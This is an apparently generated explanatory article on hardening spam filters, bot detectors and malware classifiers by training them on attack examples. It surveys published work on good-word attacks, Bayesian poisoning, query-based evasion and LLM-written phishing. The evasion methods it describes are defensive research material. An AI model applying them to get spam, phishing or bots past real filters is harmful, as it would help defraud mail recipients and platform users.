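# Training classifiers on attack examples outside computer vision: spam, fake news and fake accounts

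## What attack examples are and how classifiers are trained on them

A classifier is a program that learns from correctly labelled examples to sort items into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. An adversarial example, or attack example, is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a classifier mislabels it, while its true label stays the same. A spam message with some harmless words added is still spam, but a filter may let it through. The filter's builders can write such messages themselves and add them to the training data, labelled as spam. This is a form of hardening, or making a classifier harder to fool. Researchers in image recognition do it routinely. Builders of detectors (classifiers that flag unwanted items such as spam, fake news or fake accounts) do it less often, even though they face real attackers every day.

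*Adversarial machine learning for protecting against online manipulation* (Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues, 2021) formally defines an adversarial example. Let $f$ be a classifier that correctly labels an input $x$, so that $f(x) = y$, where $y$ is the true label. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to produce $\tilde{x} = x + \delta$. The result is an adversarial example if $f(\tilde{x}) \neq y$ although $y$ is still the correct label, and if $\delta$ is too small for a person to notice. When nobody can see the change to a picture, the picture still shows what it showed before, so its label stays correct. Outside pictures, even a small change may change the correct label, so the attacker has to preserve it in some other way.

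### How image recognition made them famous

Researchers were already defeating spam filters in 2004, but attack examples got their usual name and became well known through work on images. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They could change a network's prediction at will by adding an imperceptible, carefully computed change to a test image. The same altered images also caused errors in networks with a different number of layers or different training data, so an attacker did not need a copy of the network under attack. The definition has changed little since then. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that is very close to a real one but gets the wrong output.

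The best-known case is a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, altered a photograph that a network had recognised correctly, and the network then labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Each change was about as large as the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. Their recipe, the fast gradient sign method, is a single formula:

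$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, and $\theta$ stands for the classifier's internal settings. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether increasing or decreasing each pixel's value would raise the loss. The method ignores the gradient's size and moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss.

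Changes this small matter because they add up across many inputs. In a simple linear classifier with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the method shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. With the same $\epsilon$ and $m$, it shifts the score a thousand times as far for an image of 100,000 numbers as for an input of 100. Small changes add up to very little in a detector that looks at only a handful of account statistics, so an attacker there has to make large ones.

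The altered stop sign showed that the change need not be invisible either. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a classifier they had built classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. The stickers are visible, but they look like graffiti, and a driver would still stop. The researchers had to search for a pattern that worked across many distances and angles, and to penalise colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Attacks on spam filters and bot detectors normally have to work under real conditions too.

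### What changes outside images

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications*, Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) write that text is harder to attack than images mainly because it is discrete. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way a pixel's brightness can. Attackers can add, delete or swap letters, replace words with near-equivalents, or add and rephrase whole sentences. One of the attacks they survey, DeepWordBug, changes words in turn to see which ones move the classifier's output most, and then misspells those. Cresci and colleagues point out that turning one verb from positive to negative can reverse the meaning of a sentence. If an edit like this makes a false report true, the report's label changes, so it is not an adversarial example.

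Accounts pose a different difficulty, because their features depend on one another. In *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots*, Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019) describe Botometer, a bot detection tool from Indiana University that computes more than 1,000 features for a Twitter account. The features cover the profile, friends, network, content, sentiment and timing, and Botometer combines them into a bot score that rises with the likelihood that software runs the account. An operator cannot change these features one at a time. Lowering the share of retweets, for example, requires publishing more posts of other kinds, which also alters the vocabulary, timing and posting rate. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) list further restrictions in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. An attacker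 cannot change some features at all, some accept only certain types of value, and some must keep a fixed relation to others.

The standard vocabulary for this comes from Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. The problem space contains the real objects, such as articles, accounts or program files, and the feature space contains the numbers that the classifier receives. A mapping $\varphi$ turns an object $z$ into its features, $\varphi(z) = x$, by simple counting and measuring. The mapping usually has no inverse, because several objects can share the same features and some combinations of features belong to no possible object. For software, it also has no usable gradient, so an attacker who has worked out the ideal feature values cannot calculate the program that would have them. They have to alter the real program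 and compute its features again. The new features rarely match the intended values exactly, and Pierazzi and colleagues call the unplanned changes side-effect features.

Pierazzi and colleagues also require an altered object to meet four demands before they count it as valid. The attacker must be able to make the change automatically, and the object must keep its function, which automated tests can check for a program. The object must look plausible to a person who inspects it. It must also survive processing that doesn't involve machine learning. For example, stripping unused code from a program undoes an attack hidden in that code, and a spelling checker would presumably undo a misspelling attack. A realistic attack example is one that could exist as a working object and still serve the attacker's purpose. Such examples usually take far longer to generate than feature vectors, but not long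 enough to keep attackers out. Pierazzi and colleagues automatically produced Android malware that got past a leading detector and a hardened version of it, taking minutes per app.

### Evasion, poisoning and access to the model

The attacks described so far are evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes an input to a classifier that has already been trained. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data. Training on attack examples defends against evasion but does not remove the risk of poisoning. If a detector is repeatedly retrained on what users submit, attackers can tamper with its training data through their own submissions.

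*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its training data and architecture, and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be scores or only final decisions. A grey-box attacker knows something in between, such as which features the detector uses. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool an image classifier. A black-box attacker can also build a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge, and reuse the results against the real target.

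A bot operator who sees only which accounts survive is a black-box attacker with very little feedback. Defenders have white-box access to their own model, so they can generate stronger attack examples than most outsiders could, but these may not resemble what outsiders send. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by simple means such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

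### The min-max objective and its cheaper relatives

Goodfellow and colleagues were already using attack examples for defence in 2014. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits on an equal mix of clean and altered images, and kept producing new altered images against the current version of the network. Its error rate on attack examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then gave the procedure the form that most later work uses:

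$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out.

- $L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ is the loss of a classifier with settings $\theta$ on the altered input. The label $y$ carries no alteration, and this is how the formula expresses that the true label stays the same.
- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes that the attacker may make. For images it is often "no pixel moves by more than $\epsilon$".
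- $\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}}$ is the attacker's task: find the allowed change that does the most damage.
- $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}$ takes the average of that worst damage over inputs and labels from the data $\mathcal{D}$.
- $\min_{\theta}$ is the defender's task: choose the settings for which this average is as low as possible.

Adversarial training, in the strict sense, is a continuous loop that alternates between the two tasks. For each batch, a program alters every image in several small steps in the direction that raises the loss, pulling the image back inside $\mathcal{S}$ whenever a step takes it outside. This method is called projected gradient descent. The program then adjusts $\theta$ so that the classifier does better on the altered images, and repeats the process on the next batch with the adjusted classifier.

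If the worst-case loss is close to zero, no change in $\mathcal{S}$ can fool the classifier. This guarantee holds only if the program finds the worst change, or comes near it, and nothing proves that it does. Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and kept arriving at similar losses, which is good evidence that the search comes near the worst change, though it cannot rule out a rare worse point. The guarantee is also limited to changes in $\mathcal{S}$. A simple distance is a tolerable stand-in for "looks the same" in images, but for an article the set would have to contain every rewriting that leaves a false story false, and it is hard to see how anyone would write that down as a formula.

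Even with images, progress has been slow, and robust models tend to be less accurate on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy under attack. The most robust model on the collection's public leaderboard now reaches 75.28%, with 93.6% on unaltered images, according to Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026). Bunzel also compared 184 hardened models with ordinary ones of the same or a related design. On average, the hardened models were between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, depending on the image collection and the allowed changes. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) gives one common explanation, originally from Ilyas and colleagues: some features help a classifier on ordinary data but are easy to disturb, so a robust classifier has to do without them.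 The loss is not inevitable, since in the digit experiment of Goodfellow and colleagues the error on clean images fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%. A model can also learn to resist the attack used in training but remain vulnerable to others, according to *Does simple trump complex?* (2025).

Dyrmishi and colleagues estimate that the continuous loop also takes 8 to 10 times as much computing as normal training for a neural network, and they distinguish it from two procedures that take less. In adversarial retraining, the defender generates attack examples once, adds them to the original data and trains the classifier again on the combined set. This works with any learning algorithm, including older ones that are not neural networks. In adversarial fine-tuning, the defender first trains normally for some passes through the data, then for further passes on attack examples alone. With retraining,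 the attack examples target the classifier as it was before retraining, so the new version may have weak points of its own that nobody has looked for.

### An invented bot detector

Suppose a detector scores each account as $0.6r + 0.4u$, where $r$ is the share of retweets among its posts and $u$ is the share of posts with links, and flags every account above 0.5. A bot with $r = 0.9$ and $u = 0.8$ scores 0.86, so the detector flags it. Its operator then cuts the retweets and a few of the links, which lowers $r$ to 0.3 and $u$ to 0.75. The score falls to 0.48, and the detector no longer flags the account. The account is still a bot that spreads links, so it is an adversarial example.

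The defender adds examples of this kind to the data and retrains. Retweets now separate bots from people less well, so the new formula is $0.2r + 0.8u$. The disguised bot scores 0.66 and the detector catches it. But a journalist who seldom retweets and mostly posts links to articles, with $r = 0.2$ and $u = 0.7$, now scores 0.60 instead of 0.40, and the detector flags her. Retraining moved weight from the retweet share, which was useful but easy to fake, to the link share, which is high for some honest people as well as for bots.

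Retraining stops there until the operator reacts, most obviously by cutting links. At $r = 0.3$, $u = 0.5$ the score is 0.46, and the bot evades the classifier again. Adversarial training would have generated this change too and adjusted the classifier to it. Even when the change works, it makes the bot less useful to the operator, because the account exists to spread links and now spreads fewer of them per post.

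The example also shows that a feature vector can hide how much work a change takes in the problem space. Suppose the bot used to publish 100 posts, 90 of them retweets, and its client still wants the 90 retweets. To lower their share from 0.9 to 0.3, somebody has to write 200 more posts that are not retweets, for a total of 300. This would triple the account's activity, which a detector could pick up if it also counted posts per day.

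### Measuring success

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test items that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share of attack examples that it gets right. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified items that the classifier gets wrong after they are altered. If a detector catches 80 bots and 60 of them get through after alteration, the attack success rate is 75%, and the robust accuracy on those 80 altered bots is 25%.

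Accuracy can flatter a detector when its targets are rare. Among 1,000 accounts with 100 bots, a detector that flags nothing at all is 90% accurate. Many studies therefore report the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision $P$, the share of flagged items that deserve it, with recall $R$, the share of targets found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The detector that flags nothing has an F1 score of 0. One that flags 120 accounts, 80 of them bots, has a precision of 0.67, a recall of 0.80 and an F1 score of 0.73, although its accuracy is 94%.

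ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive item, such as a bot, above a random negative one, such as a person's account. Guessing gives 50%. The measure can mislead because it ignores the detector's threshold for flagging an item. Before retraining, the disguised bot above scored 0.48 and the journalist 0.40. ROC-AUC would have counted this pair as ranked correctly, but the bot got through because it scored below the threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 would have caught the bot and spared the journalist, but it would also have flagged any honest accounts scoring between 0.45 and 0.5.

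### Fake news, social bots and the case for using attacks

Following *The science of fake news* (Lazer and colleagues, 2018), Cresci and colleagues define fake news as fabricated information that has the form of news but lacks the organisational process and intent behind real news. This definition depends partly on how an item was produced, which a detector given only the title and text has to infer from traces that a skilled writer can remove.

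Social bots are harder to define. *The Rise of Social Bots* (2014) defined a social bot as a computer algorithm that produces content and interacts with people on social media while trying to emulate them. Yang and colleagues describe social bots as accounts that software controls completely or in part, which is a more practical definition because detectors classify accounts. Cresci (2020), in *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*, finds no agreed definition, partly because many accounts mix automation with human work. A fake account misrepresents who or what runs it, whether or not it is automated. An openly automated news feed is therefore a bot but not a fake account, and a paid troll can run a fake account by hand under an invented name. Attack examples by definition keep their true label, but experts who disagree about whether a half-automated account is a bot will also disagree about whether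 an altered version still is one.

There is less doubt that attackers adapt. In one experiment that Cresci reports, social media users recognised older bots 91% of the time and newer ones 24%. Platforms had removed 60% of the older bots and 5% of the newer ones.

Cresci and colleagues argue that fake news and bot detection face adversaries by nature, so defenders there should gain the most from attacking their own models first and training on the results. As evidence, they cite Grover, a program that writes news articles and was also the best tool for recognising its own output. It told machine-written from human-written text with 92% accuracy, which is a different task from telling false from true. They also cite generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two neural networks train against each other. A generator produces artificial data, a discriminator tries to tell it from real data,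 and each improvement in one forces the other to improve. Researchers have improved bot detection by using GANs to generate artificial bots as extra training data.

Some of these cases stretch the definition. A GAN outputs a new item, with no original $x$ and no change $\delta$, and its generator learns to imitate real data rather than to get past a particular detector. Cresci and colleagues still count such work as adversarial, but even with this broad definition they find little adversarial work. Most studies of fake news and bots looked for attacks, and few used them to improve a detector. They write that such efforts are "few and far between" outside computer vision. Their article is a short overview, not a systematic count, but Pierazzi and colleagues had found a similar imbalance in a neighbouring field two years earlier. Of more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning from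 the preceding six years, roughly 40 dealt with malware, and many of those worked only in the feature space.

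## Spam filters: attacks and defences since 2004

Spammers were producing attack examples before the term existed. In August 2003 the programmer Paul Graham, an early advocate of statistical spam filters, reported in *So Far, So Good* that some spam now seemed designed to get past them (Graham, 2003). He thought spammers could do this only by adding more innocent words or using fewer incriminating ones. His own filter was still catching over 99.7% of spam. Within two years, researchers had tried both methods and begun to test defences.

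### How a Bayesian filter adds up words

A Bayesian filter counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and turns the two counts into a weight. The usual version, naive Bayes, treats the words in a message as independent of one another, so their weights simply add up:

$$\text{score} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(w_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(w_i \mid \text{legitimate})}$$

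The first term reflects the proportion of all mail that is spam. Each term in the sum is the weight of one word $w_i$, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter blocks every message that scores above a threshold. The score doesn't depend on where a word appears or whether it makes sense there, so a spammer can lower it by pasting words that are more common in legitimate mail at the bottom of the message.

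Suppose a filter blocks messages that score 3 or more, the point at which spam is about 20 times as likely as legitimate mail. A spam message scores 6. The spammer adds three innocent words, each with a weight of -1.2 because it is about 3.3 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. The score falls to 2.4 and the message passes.

The defender now adds messages like this one to the training data, labelled as spam. The three words have become more common in spam, so their weights shrink to -0.5 each. The altered message scores 4.5 and the filter catches it. The spammer would now need seven such words instead of three. But suppose a pharmacy sends a customer a genuine message with 5 points of suspicious words and the same three innocent ones. It scored 1.4 before retraining and now scores 3.5, so the filter blocks it.

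### Graham-Cumming's attack on his own filter

Graham had argued in 2002 that spammers could not find the right words, because the most innocent words are the names of a person's friends and the vocabulary of their work, which differ for every recipient. John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the Bayesian filter POPFile, tested this and presented two attacks on POPFile at a conference at MIT in 2004. He later described them in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006), a review of the evidence.

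The first attack added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. The second added random words and a web bug, a remote image that notifies the sender when somebody opens the message. Graham-Cumming trained a second Bayesian filter on the words in each message that got through. After 10,000 messages to a single user, the second filter had identified a small set of words that would get spam past the first.

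The words were as personal as Graham had predicted. "Berkshire" and "Marriott" worked on Graham-Cumming's mail, and a participant in the mailing-list discussion *spam classification breaker* guessed that he had once attended a conference there. The participant's own filter did not treat either word as innocent. But spammers did not necessarily need 10,000 messages to find such words. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, reported that he had also looked at public web text around his email address, and that his filter treated about 40% of the uncommon words there as purely legitimate. This method was less effective than the attack with feedback, but it required no feedback, so blocking remote images, which stops the web bug, does not prevent it.

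### Good-word attacks

Graham-Cumming had attacked one person's filter. In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, attacked filters trained on the mail of many people and counted the words needed to get half of the blocked spam through. They used 500,000 messages that volunteers at Hotmail had labelled as spam or legitimate, and trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up word weights but chooses them to separate the two classes as well as possible.

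Adding random dictionary words to a spam message made it look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already using them. Adding common English words helped messages get past the filter, but it usually took more than 1,000 words. The best method without access to the filter was to add words that are frequent in ordinary English and rare in spam, using public collections of both to choose them.

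An attacker who can send test messages does much better. Lowd and Meek's program starts with one spam message and one legitimate one, and swaps words until it has two messages that differ by a single word and fall on opposite sides of the threshold. It then adds each dictionary word in turn to the message that is only just spam, and counts the word as good if the message gets through. A longer version of the search also identifies the good words with the largest weights.

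| How the attacker finds the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Public word frequencies, no test messages | 112 words | 149 words |
| First good words found | 59 words (3,083 tests) | 20 words (4,262 tests) |
| Best good words found | 29 words (61,982 tests) | 9 words (68,987 tests) |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, but it was easier to defeat with test messages because it relied on a few words with very large weights. Lowd and Meek retrained it with a stronger penalty on large weights, without using any attack examples, and the attacks then needed 60 to 100% more words. The filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes.

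Their main defence was adversarial retraining. They added up to 100 good words to each spam message in a set of 5,000 messages, then put several copies of the set into the training data. Before retraining, the attacks had reduced the amount of blocked spam by 63% to more than 99%, depending on the filter and the word list. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much altered spam as they had unaltered spam before the attack.

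Lowd and Meek's totals did not show the kind of harm done to the pharmacy's message in the invented example. They compared filters that each blocked 10% of legitimate mail, so a general loss of accuracy would have appeared as less spam caught. The retrained filters caught slightly more unaltered spam than before. Retraining could still have changed whose legitimate mail was blocked, since only the total was fixed. Lowd and Meek did not report a new search for good words against the retrained filters. They wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that defenders can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists of good words, and called the experiment preliminary.

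### Bayesian poisoning

Writers on spam often used "Bayesian poisoning" for any attack that adds words to spam, including the evasion attacks above. A true poisoning attack can work through users' reports. When users report spam full of ordinary words, the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and becomes more likely to block legitimate mail that contains them.

In an experiment reviewed by Graham-Cumming, Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. The filter's precision fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. They suggested ignoring common words or moving their weights towards neutral. Both defences change how the filter processes text, and neither requires attack examples.

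Graham-Cumming also tried to lower the weight of every spam word at once. He sent a filter large numbers of spam messages whose bodies were each a single random eight-letter word, such as HLAHEJGE. The filter retrained itself on everything it classified, so each message slightly reduced the share of spam containing any given spam word. The share of spam caught fell from 99.80% to just under 97%. He had to send 341,700 extra messages to get about 100 more spam messages delivered, and deleting rare words from the filter's database would have undone the attack. He concluded that poisoning was real but either impractical or possible to defeat.

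### Spam filtering as a game

A defender who retrains is reacting to an attack that has already happened. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) tried to calculate the attack in advance. They treated spam filtering as a game in which each side gains and loses points. In their experiments, the filter gains 1 point for every correct decision, loses 1 for every spam message it lets through, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on the run, for every legitimate message it blocks. The model can also deduct points for measuring a feature, though this penalty is negligible for email. The spammer gains 20 points for every spam message that gets through and loses points for each change, for example 1 per added word.

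Against an ordinary naive Bayes filter, the spammer's best response is to make the cheapest set of changes that brings the score below the threshold, provided the changes cost less than they earn. The spam message in the invented example is 3 points over the threshold. Three added words that each lower the score by 1.2 are enough to disguise it. They cost 3 and earn 20, so the spammer adds them. If a message needed 30 such words, they would cost more than they earn, and the spammer would send it unchanged.

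The filter's adjustment runs this calculation backwards. For an incoming message $x'$, it adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that would end up as $x'$ once the spammer had made the best reply $A$:

$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x \,:\, A(x) = x'} P(x \mid \text{spam})$$

A message that scores 2.4 and contains three of the most innocent words available would normally pass. But a spam message with a score of 6 would turn into the same message after the attack, so the adjusted filter gives it a higher probability of being spam. This defence corrects the filter's probabilities for an attack that the defender has worked out in theory. It does not add attack examples to the training data or change how the filter represents text. The min-max objective used for images follows the same logic, but it uses a fixed set of allowed changes, whereas Dalvi and colleagues assign costs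 to changes.

The test used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With a penalty of 10 for blocking legitimate mail, the ordinary filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages when nobody attacked. When the spammer could add up to 20 words, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while the adjusted filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms, the adjusted filter missed 164 and the ordinary filter missed 408.

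These results assume that each side knows the other's costs and gains, and that the spammer also knows the filter's weights. The filter is also designed for a spammer who makes the best possible reply, as the simulated spammer always did. Dalvi and colleagues conceded that such knowledge was unlikely in practice, but thought each side could make a rough guess. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter by querying it. A real spammer who picks second-best words may also be harder to anticipate than one who always picks the best, since the adjustment looks for traces of one particular strategy.

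Dalvi and colleagues also ran repeated rounds in which the spammers added words and the filter was retrained. The filter's results kept alternating between two levels. Once the spammers had overused a set of innocent words, the retrained filter stopped treating them as innocent. The spammers then dropped those words, the filter treated them as innocent again after the next retraining, and the spammers went back to using them.

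### Altered spelling and Gmail's filter

Spammers can also use Graham's other method and disguise incriminating words, by writing "vi@gra" or using characters from other alphabets that look like Latin letters. The altered word is new to the filter, so the original word's weight no longer applies. Google (2023) announced that Gmail's spam filter now uses RETVec, which turns words into numbers for the classifier and is meant to give altered spellings nearly the same numbers as the original.

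RETVec has two parts, which Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested separately. The first writes up to 16 characters of a word as 24 binary digits each. It needs no dictionary, so it can encode any spelling. The second is a small neural network that compresses the result to 256 numbers. It learned to give different versions of the same word similar numbers by training on words from 157 languages, most of them with random typing errors.

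Bursztein and colleagues tested resistance to attack by training a small language model to sort news articles by topic, then attacking it with three programs that alter letters. The attack success rate was 71.3% with SentencePiece, a widely used tool that splits words into pieces, and 44.8% with RETVec. With only the first part of RETVec, the new representation, it was 45.6%, so this part accounted for almost all of the gain. The second part was trained on random misspellings, not ones chosen to fool a classifier, and was more useful against ordinary typing errors.

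In a test on Google's own mail data, RETVec caught 38% of the spam that the previous version of the filter would have missed. Google describes this as a 38% better detection rate, but the share of spam caught rose by only about half a percentage point, which implies that the old version missed roughly 1.3% of spam and the new one about 0.8%. That is still a great many messages at Gmail's scale, and evidence from a filter in daily use is rare. Google also reports 19.4% fewer false alarms. However, RETVec offers no obvious defence against good words, because they are correctly spelled and really are common in legitimate mail.

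### Spam and phishing written by language models

Large language models (LLMs) have made misspellings less necessary. Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) studied malicious and unsolicited mail from February 2022 to April 2025 in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*. Okeke (2025) reports their estimates that AI helped to write 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically poses as a colleague or supplier. These figures depend on a detector of AI-written text, since nobody can see how a spammer wrote a message. According to KBI.Media's *New Research Finds 51% Of Spam Emails Are Now Generated Through AI*, the researchers assumed that people had written all mail sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and used that mail to measure the detector's false alarm rate. Digital Terminal's *Over Half of Spam Emails Are Now AI-Generated,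 Barracuda Research Reveals* reports that the attackers also seemed to be testing different wordings to see which got past defences. This is Graham-Cumming's method, but LLMs supply much better variations.

A phishing message that has been reworded but still asks for the same password meets the full definition of an attack example. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites an earlier finding that rewording by an LLM substantially lowered the accuracy of Gmail's filter, SpamAssassin (an open-source filter) and simpler classifiers. The paper predicts that detection will rely more on language models, some of which already match or beat classifiers trained specifically for phishing.

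Researchers have tried both kinds of defence. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) cleans up the text before classification, which changes the representation. Its evidence on LLM-written phishing is thin because the models' safeguards interfered with generation, and only 88 of about 300 generated messages were convincing enough to use in the test. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) is closer to training on attacks, with 47,575 LLM-generated emails in its data, 41,333 of them phishing. These phishing messages resembled legitimate mail more than older phishing did. A filter that learns to block them therefore has fewer differences to learn from, and presumably poses a greater risk to messages like the pharmacy's.

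LLMs also weaken Graham's argument that spammers can't know which words each recipient trusts. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) used public social media posts to generate phishing emails for particular people. LLM judges scored these emails 75 to 92% for personalisation, depending on the model that wrote them, compared with 8.6% for real phishing emails that people had reported. The scores don't measure how many of the emails would get past a filter. But the names and interests in a personal message are also the kind of words that got spam past Graham-Cumming's filter, and an attacker no longer has to send 10,000 messages to find them.

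## Realistic and unrealistic attack examples compared: text, botnet traffic and malware

Lowd and Meek hardened their spam filters with messages that a spammer could really have sent. Such examples are easy to make for spam because a message still works after words are added to it. They are much harder to make for program files or records of network traffic. Standard tools can produce examples of these in a fraction of a second, but most of them are impossible. In 2022 Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether the impossible examples still protect a classifier. They considered a defender who has no realistic attack available, or cannot practically run one thousands of times, and an attacker who needs an attack to work only once.

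The researchers compared realistic and unrealistic attack examples on three tasks: classifying short texts, detecting botnet traffic and detecting Windows malware. For each task, they hardened one copy of a classifier on unrealistic examples and another on the same number of realistic ones, then tested both copies against realistic attacks. The realistic attacks took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long per example as the fastest unrealistic attack on the same task.

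### Text: misspellings and synonyms

The unrealistic attack, DeepWordBug, misspells the words that influence the classifier most. It could turn "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy". The realistic attacks, TextFooler and PWWS, also target influential words but replace them with synonyms. TextFooler could produce "faintly executed comedy". PWWS also bases the order of replacements on how far each one would shift the classifier's prediction. DeepWordBug took 0.15 seconds per example, PWWS 0.57 and TextFooler 0.70.

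"Unrealistic" is a debatable label for misspelled text, since anyone can post a misspelled sentence and spammers have written "vi@gra" for years. Dyrmishi and colleagues justify it on the grounds that software easily catches the misspellings. A proofreading program eliminated 87.4% of the successful examples from DeepWordBug, which misspells words, but only 7.31% of those from TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms. Synonyms can slightly change the meaning, though, as in a review that calls a comedy "faintly executed."

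The classifier was DistilBERT, a compact language model. It was trained to tell positive from negative film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) and offensive from inoffensive tweets (Tweet Offensive), and to sort news into four categories (AG News). It was hardened by adversarial fine-tuning, with one pass through the ordinary data and four through attack examples.

| Data | Hardened on | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy against TextFooler | Robust accuracy against PWWS |
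|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | Nothing | 83.68% | 5.49% | 12.22% |
| | DeepWordBug | 83.40% | 9.34% | 19.57% |
| | TextFooler | 80.49% | 17.72% | 27.51% |
| Tweet Offensive | Nothing | 81.04% | 11.56% | 18.45% |
| | DeepWordBug | 77.11% | 19.20% | 28.01% |
| | TextFooler | 78.47% | 43.21% | 44.95% |
| AG News | Nothing | 89.60% | 16.07% | 32.37% |
| | DeepWordBug | 89.80% | 17.29% | 39.87% |
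| | TextFooler | 89.90% | 26.14% | 45.72% |

Training on misspellings helped in every case, but always less than training on synonyms. Training on TextFooler also protected against PWWS, which was not used in training, though the two attacks are similar. Even in the best result, the classifier mislabeled more than half of the altered texts. The effect on clean accuracy was negligible for the news data, but accuracy on the tweets fell by 2.6 to 3.9 percentage points, a difference that Dyrmishi and colleagues also call negligible.

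### Botnet traffic: the cheap examples work

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that a criminal controls remotely, for instance to send spam or overload websites. Social media accounts called "bots" are a different thing. The detectors in this test used summaries of network traffic, such as the number of connections and the bytes sent through each port, a numbered channel for one kind of traffic. The data came from CTU-13, a public collection of normal and botnet traffic recorded at a university, and covered the botnets Neris, Rbot and Virut.

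Many of these numbers depend on one another. The total number of bytes, for example, must equal the number of connections multiplied by the bytes per connection. The unrealistic attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method for images, which changes each number separately. None of its examples satisfied the rules. The realistic attack, FENCE, also follows the gradient, but it groups related numbers into families. It changes the number with the largest gradient, then recalculates the rest of its family to match. All its examples satisfied the rules, and by design they can be turned back into raw traffic. FENCE took 0.95 seconds per example, while PGD took 0.12 seconds.

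Here the defence was adversarial training in the strict sense, with new attack examples generated throughout training. Before hardening, the Neris detector caught none of the traffic that FENCE had altered, the Rbot detector caught 84.85% and the Virut detector caught 70.84%. After training on either PGD or FENCE, all three caught 100%. Training on PGD even reduced ordinary performance less. On Virut, ROC-AUC fell from 79.96% to 78.75% with PGD and to 71.91% with FENCE.

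A perfect score is limited evidence of a good detector here. The attacks only disguised botnet traffic as normal traffic, so a detector that flagged everything would also have scored 100%. ROC-AUC would not necessarily reveal an increase in false alarms, which matter a great deal when less than 1% of the traffic comes from a botnet. The Rbot detector also started with a poor ROC-AUC of 63.52%.

### Windows malware: the cheap examples fail

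AIMED, the realistic attack on malware, alters the program file itself. It makes ten changes to a malicious program, then checks that the result still works by running it in a sandbox, an isolated system where malware can do no harm. It keeps the most promising variants and alters them further, a trial-and-error method known as a genetic algorithm. AIMED took 45.3 seconds per example, compared with 0.002 seconds for PGD.

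Dyrmishi and colleagues also tried MoEvA2, an attack that falls between the realistic and unrealistic ones. It is a genetic algorithm too, but it alters feature vectors instead of files and follows rules that an expert wrote as formulas. For example, a file cannot use more individual Windows functions than its recorded total. All of MoEvA2's examples obeyed the rules, but there was no guarantee that a working program with those features could exist. The attack took 36 seconds per example.

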